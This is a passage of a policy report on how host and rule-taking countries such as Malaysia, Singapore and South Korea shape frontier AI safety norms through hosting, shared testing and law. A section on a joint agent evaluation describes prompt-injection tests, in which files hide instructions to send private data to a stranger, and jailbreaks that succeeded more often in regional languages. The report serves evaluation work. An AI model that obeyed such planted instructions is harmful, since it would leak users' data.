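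A related American project could make smuggling harder. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, with cryptographic checks on shipments and faster processing for trusted shippers. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money. Such a system might detect chips that went missing on the way to a data centre, but it could not monitor how people used the chips that arrived.

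Pax Silica has also met public resistance in the Philippines, a prospective host. Tens of thousands of people protested against the alliance over a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). A government under such pressure may demand more from investors or refuse them. Johor's rejections suggest that such demands would probably concern water and electricity before biological weapons.

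### A second site or a second regulator

Each new host country gives developers another place to train models, and one more government gains authority over that training. Which effect matters more depends largely on the developer's home country.

| Developer and site | Governments with direct authority over the training | What hosting adds |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Abu Dhabi | United States, California, UAE | A second country's authority, and more compute |
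| Chinese company in Johor | China, Malaysia | A second country's authority, and chips it could not import at home |
| Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | UAE | Perhaps a new frontier developer |

An American company escapes very little regulation by training models in the Gulf, because the American and European rules that already applied to it still do. Unlike moving a ship to another country's flag, hosting in this case adds one government's authority without removing another's. Foreign sites weaken safety more indirectly, by letting developers expand faster than slow American grid connections would allow, before governments have improved their methods for testing the resulting models.

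For a Chinese developer the effect on capability is more direct, because sites in Southeast Asia provide chips that American controls would otherwise deny it. But if the model is trained in Johor, Malaysia's government is the only one outside China that can inspect the site during training. It could ask the developer for a risk assessment, which no Western regulator could demand at that stage. The developer might refuse and go back to using fewer or less powerful chips in China, but that would still slow it down.

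Norms could weaken most if the UAE ever gained a frontier developer of its own. This could happen because G42 has approval for enough chips to cross California's threshold for frontier developers. The developer would answer mainly to a government with a stake in its success. The main outside check would be the American chip licence, whose published conditions concern security.

A second regulator would also be useful if the first one dropped its rules. If Malaysia and the UAE had required reports of large training runs on their territory, governments would still have received some of this information after the US reporting requirement ended. The reports would have covered only a small part of the world's compute, since nearly three quarters of it is in the United States, but frontier runs are few and a single site can host one.

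So far hosts have mostly added computing capacity. The four powers exist in law, and governments have used each of them for other purposes, but no host is known to have applied any of them to a frontier model. Malaysia's permit rule still suggests that a host can act fast. Malaysia issued the formal rule about four months after the minister publicly described the American request, because a country without chips has no AI data centres. The United States supplies those chips, so an American request for safety reports would probably get a similar response, but Washington has not made one.

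Hosts could act without an American request. The company behind Heron already has to write a risk assessment for Europe and a safety framework for California. Abu Dhabi or Johor could require copies of both before renewing a site's licence. The company would not have to write anything new or stop construction, and the host would know for the first time what people were training on its territory.

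## Singapore: attracting AI firms and researchers while sharing safety tests

Singapore let many data centres go to Malaysia, but it still competes for the companies and researchers who build AI systems. It also organises international work on how to test those systems for safety. These roles could conflict, because a country that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to ask little of them. So far Singapore has mostly avoided the conflict by keeping its approach voluntary.

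### Manus and the limits of moving

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The start-up launched Manus in March 2025, then turned Manus into a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China.

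Meta completed its purchase of Manus, formally a Singaporean company, in late December 2025, for about $2 billion according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Meta said that most of Manus's employees were in Singapore, that no Chinese owners would remain and that the company would stop operating in China.

China reviewed the sale anyway. On 27 April 2026, its main planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement that gave no reason (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law. The order came four months after the deal closed, and Gordon thought it was unclear how Meta could undo the acquisition (*China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

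Meta did undo its acquisition of Manus. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it would delete data some of them had generated since the acquisition, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It has since raised more than $500 million and is considering a Hong Kong stock listing, according to Begeek's *L’échec avec Meta n’a pas freiné les ambitions de Manus* (2026).

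China could still reverse the sale of Manus after the company had moved its legal home and most of its staff abroad. One reason may be that China still had power over the people involved. NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) relays reports that Beijing had stopped two co-founders from leaving the country. The business had also grown out of companies registered in Beijing, which gave China a claim to the technology.

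China's commerce ministry had said that companies must obey Chinese laws on outward investment, technology exports, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. A home country could use similar powers against a frontier developer that moved to Singapore to avoid safety testing, although these laws are not safety rules and Manus is not a frontier developer.

### What a host gains from having researchers

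Singapore could require AI companies that employ researchers there to report serious incidents, or it could protect employees who report dangers to the government. But having the researchers nearby doesn't give officials much control over a model. An engineer in Singapore may work on a system whose servers are in Malaysia, while managers in California decide when to release it. Researchers can also leave the country more easily than a data centre can be moved.

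Singapore gets more influence from bringing researchers together. In April 2025 it held a meeting of scientists, companies and governments that produced the first Singapore Consensus, a list of the AI safety research problems that participants thought most urgent. They sorted the problems into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are safe from the start, and controlling systems after release.

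*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a second meeting in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. More than 20 work for universities, public agencies or research groups in Singapore, a large share for a small country. It adds a fourth research area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because prevention has not been enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving them only the access they need and making sure people can interrupt them.

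Competitors can agree on such a list because sharing the research gives rivals little advantage. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities, for example, does not help a rival build a better model. Competition also explains why the agreement requires so little. Bengio and colleagues state that it is not a policy document, and no company promised to delay a release or publish a test result. They also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

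### The international testing network

Singapore also belongs to a network of government bodies that test AI, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes how the members agreed in December 2025 to change its mandate and rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China took part in the Singapore Consensus through its scientists but is not a member of the network.

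The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name, and its members don't all want the same thing from it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. In early 2025, Singapore led a test of chatbots in ten languages, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents.

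Singapore has its own reason to care how safe models are in languages other than English. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that in Singapore's earlier challenge, attempts to break through models' safeguards succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. If developers test mainly in English, Singapore's neighbours may get a less safe product.

### How nine institutes tested AI agents

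*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise in detail. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking.

For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two models as agents. Model A was larger and closed, while Model B was smaller and had open weights. Each agent received 156 tasks in each language, along with simulated tools that could not cause real harm. The tasks were of three kinds:

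- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, for instance to send private data to a stranger. The agent passes if it does not carry out the hidden instruction and does not refuse the user's request.
- The user asks for something harmless that could go wrong, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

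The institutes translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the agents on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and sent the records to the other institutes, where human annotators marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two more models, C and D, judged the same attempts so the institutes could see whether an AI judge could replace the annotators.

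| Measure | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, tasks passed (mean 46%) | 33% | 57% |
| Model B, tasks passed (mean 23%) | 14% | 35% |
| Judge C, disagreement with humans | 15% | 36% |
| Judge D, disagreement with humans | 23% | 41% |

In the earlier chatbot exercise, people judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

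Model A passed 46 percent of tasks, but it didn't necessarily do something dangerous in the other 54 percent. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to operate its tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canada's testers found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

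The differences between languages are uncertain too. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate of 46 percent by about 8 points in either direction:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08

Model A passed 57.1 percent of tasks in English and 47.4 percent in Farsi. Some of that gap could be noise, especially since each language was run only once. Model B did better in French than in English. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that safeguards are generally weaker outside English, although the earlier chatbot exercise did find a small gap.

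### Where the testers disagreed

The AI judges were usually more lenient than the people. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask for details. People failed the agent because it had begun to comply, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

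The human annotators also disagreed with one another. They had to decide whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some marked doubtful cases as impossible to assess, while others forced them into a pass or a fail. The English baseline also varies within the report. Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1 percent in Canada's chapter and 60 percent in France's, and neither chapter explains the difference.

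For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two sets of security puzzles. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the Office's role. The testers changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of puzzles had the largest effect, while most settings made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes.

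Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The report also contradicts itself about the effect of making the models' output more random. In its analysis, Model E got worse and Model F was unaffected, but its summary of key findings states the opposite.

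The exercise was meant to find out how to test agents, so these faults don't make it a failure. But they suggest that a government should be careful about blocking a model based on one such score.

### Who controls the tests

Singapore is a rule-taking country, but other governments used its software, annotation guides and methods of analysis in these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models.

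Kenya had less control. It wrote ten new fraud tasks and their tools for the agent exercise, translated the tests into Kiswahili and marked the results, but Singapore ran the tasks. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could spot the errors in Kiswahili but had no documented way to run a better test itself. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member.

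Money explains only part of this division. Canada, a rich country, also ran no models in any of the exercises, and Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada or Kenya had wanted to. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Kenya could then repeat its fraud tests when a developer released a new model, without waiting for Singapore.

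### How a shared test could become a norm

A test can become standard practice without a law if enough people come to expect it. Testers first need common methods, because buyers can't compare models that were measured in different ways. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network this year. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026, including that evaluators should make their tests repeatable and consider different languages. In July the members completed their first full guidance for outside evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, get a model's best performance, keep records and make results comparable.

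Buyers could then start asking for the results. Suppose the Nairobi bank that uses Heron, the hypothetical Californian model, asks for fraud tests in Kiswahili before renewing its contract. Heron's maker might ignore one bank, but it would find it harder to ignore the banks and government agencies of ten members if they all asked for the same test, which it would need to run only once. Other developers would expect the same request and test their models before selling them. After a few years, a developer without results would have to explain why, and an insurer or a court might treat the lack of testing as carelessness.

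So far only the common methods exist. The network's guidance is voluntary, and its exercises can't yet help buyers choose a model. The agent report labels its models A and B, and the chatbot report names Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but doesn't show which scored worse. A developer loses nothing from a bad score if its model isn't identified. European port inspectors, by contrast, name the flag states whose ships have bad records. Anonymity probably made sense while the methods were rough, but a norm that relies on buyers would eventually need named results.

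The pace of publication is also a problem. The network published three exercises in about eight months, but Adan and colleagues found none in the following sixteen months. Agents have become much more capable since July 2025, so a buyer would need newer tests than those the network has shared.

### The objection that testers cannot act

Like Britain's institute, nearly all such bodies lack the power to act on what they find. If Singapore's institute discovered that an agent would readily help with fraud, it could tell the developer and publish the result, but the developer could release the agent anyway. The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports the objection by saying that better methods are not enough without accountability.

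One defence of testing without enforcement power is that developers might be more willing to let an outside institute look for flaws if it can't fine them, so the institute may learn more. That could be true of careful developers, but careless ones can refuse to be tested.

A test can also be enforced by a different body from the one that runs it. The EU AI Office, which took part in the hacking tests, can restrict or withdraw models, so a method that Singapore helped develop could provide evidence in a European case. Singapore's financial regulator could also require banks to use only agents that had passed a fraud test, and the institute would not need any new powers. In both cases, Singapore's work would matter only if a regulator used it.

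### Light, trusted or neutral

It is hard to tell whether Singapore's voluntary approach attracts AI companies because it imposes few requirements or because their customers trust it. El Salvador and Argentina also have light rules, which evidently have not been enough on their own to attract these companies. But both countries lack Singapore's courts, universities and internet connections, so light rules may still matter.

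*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that trust attracts AI companies to Singapore. Outsiders cannot fully explain what a large model does even if they can inspect its weights, so they have to rely on audits and certificates from institutions they trust. Singapore can supply these because it works with the United States, China and the EU without committing itself to any of them. The argument is plausible, but Tran supports it with case studies and does not test whether companies moved to Singapore for this reason.

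The Manus case suggests that Singapore also attracts AI firms because it is neither China nor the United States. When Meta bought Manus, it promised to end the company's Chinese ownership and operations and said nothing about light AI rules. If other Chinese founders move to Singapore for similar reasons, they might accept a safety test as a condition of moving. But China's order has made the move less valuable to them, however strict or relaxed Singapore's rules are.

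Companies' stated plans are weak evidence of how they will respond to regulation. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the EU AI Act to slow innovation, and 16 percent were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad. A start-up that dislikes a proposed law has a reason to threaten to leave. It would be more useful to know how many left after the law took effect, and whether they went to places with lighter rules or to places with more investors and customers.

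Singapore could also look at which companies volunteer for its tests. If trust is valuable, companies that sell to banks and hospitals should volunteer more often than those that sell games, and should win contracts more easily afterwards. If companies come to Singapore mainly for the light rules, few should volunteer unless the government pays.

The best evidence on whether light rules or trust attracts AI firms to Singapore would come from making one test compulsory. Singapore could require fraud tests for AI agents sold to its larger banks but not smaller ones, then compare the two groups' suppliers before and after the requirement takes effect. If light rules attracted the suppliers, some of those selling to larger banks would leave or stop investing. If trust mattered more, most would stay, and some might advertise their test results to customers abroad. The risk would be small, because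 companies that sell agents to banks probably already expect questions about fraud.

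## South Korea and other early adopters of frontier AI law

South Korea has no frontier AI developer of its own, but on 22 January 2026 it brought into force a law that imposes duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Singapore helps to write safety tests but doesn't require developers to pass them. A few other rule-taking countries have drafted laws like South Korea's, and many more have published guidance. Such laws could help make safety duties normal worldwide, or they could give the appearance of regulation without changing what developers do.

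### How adoption can spread a norm

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm can spread between governments. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough others follow, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which more governments adopt it largely to look respectable. Finnemore and Sikkink called this stage a norm cascade. Eventually people take the norm for granted, as most now do with women's right to vote.

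"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) found that a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly before about a third of the world's countries have adopted it. About 60 countries supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, for example, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. It also matters which countries adopt a norm, because some norms can't achieve their purpose without certain countries, such as the main producers of a weapon.

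If a norm cascade requires a third of the UN's 193 members, it would take about 64 countries. South Korea and the EU's 27 members, 28 countries in all, have binding duties on frontier developers, and the EU countries adopted theirs through a single law. The United States and China matter most because nearly all the developers are there. A cascade is therefore some way off, though South Korea's law could serve as a model for other governments.

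The Brussels effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules through companies. A company that must follow a strict EU rule in Europe may follow it everywhere, because making separate versions of its product would cost more. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU AI Act will set a global standard this way.

People also use the term more loosely. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four meanings, including EU laws that apply directly to foreign companies and EU laws that other legislatures copy. Copying a law is different from changing what companies do. Chile could copy the EU's Act while developers ignored Chile, or developers could sell Chileans the same model they sell Europeans even if Chile passed no law.

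### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korean officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, as Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). They were the first from a single country, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

The Act's frontier duties cover "high-performance AI", meaning models that meet three conditions. Their training must have used at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). They must also use cutting-edge technology and pose risks that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains.

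The EU's threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally have systemic-risk duties in the EU but no high-performance AI duties in South Korea. The Korean duties also apply only to models that use cutting-edge technology, so older models could become exempt as the field advances, even if they were still dangerous.

When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in use, Korean or foreign, met the conditions. Outside estimates already put some American models above 10^26 operations, so either the other two conditions excluded them or the science ministry did not accept the estimates. The frontier duties won't apply to anyone until the ministry decides that a model qualifies.

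A company with a qualifying model may have to make a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. It must then report to the ministry on what it has done. In an August 2026 survey that examined the Act, Schwab and colleagues found that it names no catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Act addresses risk in general, along with harm to infrastructure, public health, rights and financial stability.

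The Korean law firm Shin & Kim explains that the Act distinguishes developers, who develop and provide AI, from companies that build products or services on a developer's AI. If a bank in Seoul offered customers an assistant based on Heron, the hypothetical Californian model, Heron's maker would be the developer and the bank would be in the second group. A company that used Heron only internally would not seem to be providing it to anyone, so the Korean Act may have a gap in coverage before release, much like the EU's.

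The Act applies to foreign companies whenever their systems affect users or markets in South Korea. Those without an office in the country may have to appoint a local agent whom officials can contact. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check that they comply before launching a product there.

The penalties are very small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). Companies can be fined for failing to tell users about generative AI, failing to appoint a required agent, or disobeying an order from the ministry. A developer that neglected its risk plan would therefore be fined only after it also ignored an order to fix the problem. Heron's maker, with a turnover of $20 billion, could face an EU fine of $600 million, about 30,000 times the Korean maximum.

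The ministry can also inspect companies and order them to suspend or correct a violation. If Heron earned $36.5 million a year in South Korea, or $100,000 a day, a one-day suspension would cost it five times the maximum fine. But a company that disobeyed the order would risk only the fine, so compliance would depend largely on its wish to stay on good terms with the government. India had more leverage over Mastercard because it could stop the company from issuing new cards.

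| Feature | EU rules for the most powerful models | South Korea's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | Meets one of three conditions |
| Explicit duty to test the model | Yes | No |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Yes, to the AI Office | None in the Act or its decree |
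| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won |

Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about testing. Their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but a later section lists Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. Article 30 tells companies that provide "high-impact" AI to make an effort to have it certified beforehand. High-impact AI means uses that can seriously affect people, such as loan screening. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation of the law, includes the assessment of school pupils among these uses. A duty to make an effort, and only for certain uses, is much weaker than the EU's duty to test a model, so the abstract seems more accurate.

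The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none are likely before 22 January 2027. During that year, observers can learn whether the ministry identifies any high-performance models and publishes workable instructions, but not how developers behave when they risk a penalty. In July 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice for companies above the compute threshold, which might close part of the gap in incident reporting.

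The light penalties fit the government's aims. The Act is partly meant to promote the AI industry, and in April 2025 the science minister repeated that regulation would stay at a minimum, according to the International Trade Administration (2025). Even so, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticised the Act for using blunt compute thresholds and demanding paperwork instead of measuring how systems perform. ITIF is an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology.

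Training compute is a crude measure of a model's capability, because a developer can make a model more capable without using more compute. But few foreign governments have the access or the staff to measure performance themselves, so reports from developers may be all that South Korea can get at first. The weakness in its system is that companies lose little by not sending them.

### Japan's guidance and the copies of EU law

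Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it sets no fines. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule aimed at general-purpose AI.

Japanese guidance can still be demanding. A June 2026 guideline requires government departments to use checklists when they buy generative AI. Suppliers must show that they tested a system before release, and the government checks it again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A developer that wants Japanese government contracts may therefore face more pressure to test its model than one that sells to the public in South Korea, though the guideline covers only government purchases.

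Brazil and Chile have drafted laws much closer to the EU's, but neither has passed. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024 and would require both developers and the companies that use their AI to carry out evaluations. One Chilean expert described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the EU Act. Universities, businesses and civil society groups opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

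Brazil's 2023 bill, like the EU Act, would require providers to report serious incidents, but it leaves the deadline to authorities that have not yet set one. Brazil already has 18 binding provisions on general-purpose AI, more than anywhere else in the survey except the EU. They come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules. One, for example, requires courts to report AI incidents within 72 hours, but none requires model developers to assess or test their models.

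The EU Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for powerful general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions had borrowed the idea of high-risk uses but that none had adopted the EU's model category by name. Chile's bill, for instance, defines general-purpose AI as a system and does not separately define the model inside it. A duty on the system may therefore apply to the company that built a chatbot but not to the one that trained the model.

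CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few countries had copied the EU's AI rules. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, though it singled out Peru for two AI laws that resemble the EU's. Analysts doubted that Peru could enforce them. Schwab and colleagues found that Peru had prohibitions covering general-purpose AI, including a criminal law, but nothing on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting. An expert they interviewed in Canada did not expect that country to adopt a general AI law.

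Kenya and Nigeria also have bills with strict duties on developers. Like Brazil and Chile, they have smaller AI industries than Japan or Singapore, which prefer voluntary rules. This may be because a country with few AI companies gives up little by regulating foreign ones. But such a country is likely to be a small market, so developers can more easily ignore it. The survey is too small to show whether this pattern holds generally.

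### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues searched official texts from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. A language model helped find and classify provisions, researchers checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

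One study found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85, or 22 percent, were binding, and 44 of those were from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

| Area | Provisions found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | At least one in 16 jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
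| Evaluation and verification | 136, of which 6 are binding | 90 allow or require self-assessment |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 183, including 127 prohibitions | 56% of the prohibitions don't say how anyone would detect a breach |
| Incident reporting | 27 | 19 state no consequence for failing to report |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three areas according to the survey's abstract, but fifteen according to its conclusion. Taiwan may explain the difference, because it has an evaluation provision in the summary table but not in the text. Both numbers overstate the coverage. Chile, for example, reaches three areas only because the survey counts a bill that has not passed.

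The evaluation provisions are especially vague about results. They often name a kind of test, such as deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, without setting a passing score, so a developer could carry out most of the required tests, get alarming results and still comply. Only two provisions, one European and one British, call for testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which a government would need to know about a model that might help someone make a weapon.

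The survey's categories come partly from EU law, so the EU was likely to do well. Counting provisions is also a poor measure of their strength, as one clause that can stop a release may matter more than twenty recommendations. The survey records what texts require rather than what companies do, so it could not have detected the force of Japanese guidance without the interview. The same may be true of guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which banks follow because they could lose their licences if they ignored it.

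### Can a developer comply one market at a time?

The EU's rules could still protect people in countries with weak laws if developers followed them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise an April 2026 argument by the researcher Joel Christoph that this is less likely for AI than it was for privacy, because AI developers only have to vary their paperwork between markets. To comply with EU privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker set for other countries.

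Marie Iradukunda, whom the survey also cites, argued in October 2025 that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes, but they may demonstrate compliance in another way.

They disagree less than it first appears, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that EU rules could shape these models if reducing the risks means changing the model and the EU specifies its requirements early enough in the development process.

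*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that companies would be more likely to apply a rule everywhere if separate versions of a product had to diverge early in development. Suppose the EU required Heron's maker to remove detailed virology papers from the training data. A version without this restriction would need its own full training run, at enormous cost. If the EU instead required the model to refuse certain questions, the company could train one base model and add the refusals near the end, only for Europe. A filter that checks the model's finished answers would be even easier to limit to Europe.

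The law firm Slaughter and May says serving a different model in each region often takes too much computing power to be practical. It expects some companies to change their models globally and reports that Anthropic has already made changes worldwide to comply with EU rules. Others may delay or withhold products in Europe. Under earlier EU digital rules, some American companies changed only their European services, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026).

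A company will apply a rule everywhere if that costs less than keeping a separate version. With invented annual costs, the choice for Heron's maker might look like this:

| EU requirement | Cost of a separate version for Europe | Cost of applying it everywhere | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous material before training | $500 million for a second training run | $20 million in lost sales | Everywhere |
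| Train the finished model to refuse some requests | $30 million for testing and separate servers | $10 million in lost sales | Everywhere |
| Filter the model's answers | $1 million | $5 million in lost sales | Europe only |
| Publish a risk report | $100,000 | $3 million in legal risk | Europe only |

If these costs are roughly right, rule-taking countries will need their own laws to get filters as well as reports. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected transparency rules to have only a weak effect abroad, because a company can add a notice just for European customers. They thought most bans would have little effect abroad because a company can withdraw a product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

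A company's choice could change as more countries adopt the same rule. In the example, filtering answers outside Europe costs Heron's maker $5 million a year in lost sales, and keeping an unfiltered version costs $1 million. If countries with 5 percent of its non-European sales adopt the rule, the unfiltered version still saves $4.75 million in lost sales. Once countries with more than 80 percent have adopted it, that version saves less than it costs, and the company will filter answers everywhere. This is also a tipping point, but it depends on the size of the markets rather than the number of countries. South Korea could not reach it alone, and a Korean rule that required a different filter wouldn't count towards it.

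Evaluation reports might spread sooner if developers could use the same one in many countries. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposed a standard summary of each evaluation. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, what methods and statistics they used, and which dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the tests were good enough without repeating them. Christoph thinks this would best suit countries that import AI, because those trying to build an AI industry may want their own testing system. South Korea is trying to build such an industry, so it may be less willing than Kenya to accept a European report.

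### When a law exists mainly on paper

A law that nobody enforces can still support a norm. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, governments adopt norms partly to gain approval, and each new law makes countries without one look more unusual. Officials who want stricter rules can point to South Korea's law whether or not it has led to any fines. Strengthening a weak law is also easier than writing a new one. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, restricted some commercial uses of AI in 2023 but had no system for certifying that companies met its conditions. It published one in 2026, so the restriction can now work in practice.

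But a weak law can also hinder stronger safety norms. Once a government has passed an AI law, it can tell voters that it has dealt with the problem, and developers can describe themselves as regulated. In shipping, for example, some flag states signed international safety conventions and then did little to check their ships, so the number of signatures made standards look higher than they were.

Schwab and colleagues argue that an incident-reporting duty works only if it states who should receive the report, what kinds of incident must be reported, when the report is due and what happens to a company that fails to report.

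| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Consequence for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most powerful models | Model provider | "Without undue delay" | Fine |
| Brazil's rules for courts | Courts | 72 hours | Corrective order |
| India's 2026 rules for online platforms | Platforms | None stated | Loss of legal immunity |
| South Korea's financial guidelines | Financial companies | "Immediately" | None |

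Only three of the 27 reporting provisions in the survey specify both a defined deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the other is Brazil's rule for its courts. Even the EU duty on the most powerful models has no fixed legal deadline, though the voluntary Code sets one for companies that sign it. Outside the EU, no law in force in the twenty jurisdictions requires model developers to report serious incidents.

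A government can be serious about a rule without attaching a penalty to it. India plans a national incident database without penalties because companies may admit more if they don't fear punishment. That could work well for small failures that companies would otherwise hide. It seems less suitable for a disaster that a developer has strong financial reasons to hide, and India could impose penalties only in those cases.

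South Korea's law gives a ministry powers to inspect companies and order changes, so it is more than symbolic. Whether it strengthens global safety norms will depend on what the ministry does when a model clearly qualifies as high-performance AI. Asking the developer for its risk plan would take the government little effort, and announcing that it had done so would give other countries a better example to copy than the text of the Act.

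### What Europe's delays did to its imitators

The July 2026 amendment postponed the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the compliance company SpeakUp. These were the rules that other countries were most likely to have borrowed. The duties on frontier developers, which hardly any other country had copied, stayed in force, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026.

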